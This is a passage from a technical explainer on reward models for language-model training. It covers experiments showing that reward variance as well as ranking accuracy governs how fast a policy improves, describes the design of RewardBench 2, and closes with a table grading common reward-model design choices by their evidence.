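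In one experiment, researchers used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained five weaker ones on its preferences. The weaker models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth model kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but compressed its scores. They put all the scores on the same scale and trained Pythia-2.8B against each reward model with RLOO.

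| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed model raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models worked better than training directly on the ground truth. The advantage didn't last, because true quality stopped rising sooner with the less accurate models and sometimes fell. Training on accurate models also tended to reach a given quality with less drift from the starting policy.

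After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures depend heavily on the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but to train the policy slowly. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise and fall together, so their effects can't be separated. The compressed model makes it possible to isolate the effect of variance because it ranks responses as the ground truth does and differs only in the spread of its scores.

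A reward model with widely spread scores also needs to be accurate. In another experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it increased its scores the most, but true quality didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which should offset small gaps between scores but also magnifies any errors in them. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

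### How well benchmarks predict training results

Most benchmarks measure how often a reward model ranks fixed responses correctly. The compressed model would get a perfect score, so we can't predict from ranking accuracy alone how quickly a policy will improve. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can be effective for one policy and nearly useless for another, because the two policies write different responses. In their experiments, which public reward model led to the best text depended on the starting policy.

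Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict training results better. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the chance that a reward model has trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are only two responses. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, where scores were so high that the best models were hard to tell apart.

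One part of the benchmark also tests the gaps between scores, using questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.0, "green" 0.7 and "brown" 0.5. Both correct answers rank above the wrong one, but the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". Training a policy on these scores would push it toward "red" more strongly than toward correct answers in general. The benchmark therefore gives higher scores to reward models whose gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among right answers. This refines the argument about reward variance, because a spread in scores is useful only when it reflects differences in quality.

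The benchmark's scores correlated strongly with the quality of the text that a reward model picked from several samples. This fits Razin and colleagues' proof that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that task. The scores were less reliable for PPO. Malik and colleagues call them a helpful signal, but a high score didn't guarantee a good policy, especially when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages.

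In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training judges on other models' responses made them more accurate on such responses but did not improve the policy. When Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge, it gave tied scores so often that most of the possible gain from picking among four responses was lost. Developers can use a benchmark to rule out weak reward models, but they should then measure accuracy and the spread of scores on responses from the policy they intend to train.

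### Choices, evidence and verdicts

| Choice | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A single linear scoring layer | Cheap and effective, but without a comparison against deeper layers | Convention |
| Reading the last hidden layer | An informal report favors middle layers in a frozen model | Convention |
| Reading the score at the last token | No earlier position depends on the whole response | Justified by argument |
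| A larger reward model | Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, with shrinking gains | Supported by experiment |
| Starting from the policy's own family | Policies can do significantly worse with a reward model of another lineage | Supported by experiment |
| Training for one epoch | Early reports of overfitting, but later gains from longer training | Contested |
| Shifting the average score to zero | The loss ignores constants, and the shift gives fixed penalties their intended effect | Justified by argument |
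| Whitening rewards | Shorter, less preferred summaries, and no benefit at equal length | Convention |
| Bradley-Terry loss | Theory shows that it can recover true score differences, and classifiers are a workable alternative | Justified by argument |
| Comparing only responses to the same prompt | Theory favors mixing prompts, if people can compare across them reliably | Contested |
| One score per response | Token-level scores helped with safety but added almost nothing on summaries | Contested |
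| Spreading scores across the policy's responses | Compressing a perfect ranking slowed training | Supported by experiment |
| Choosing a reward model by benchmark accuracy | Predicts best-of-several selection well and reinforcement learning less reliably | Contested |
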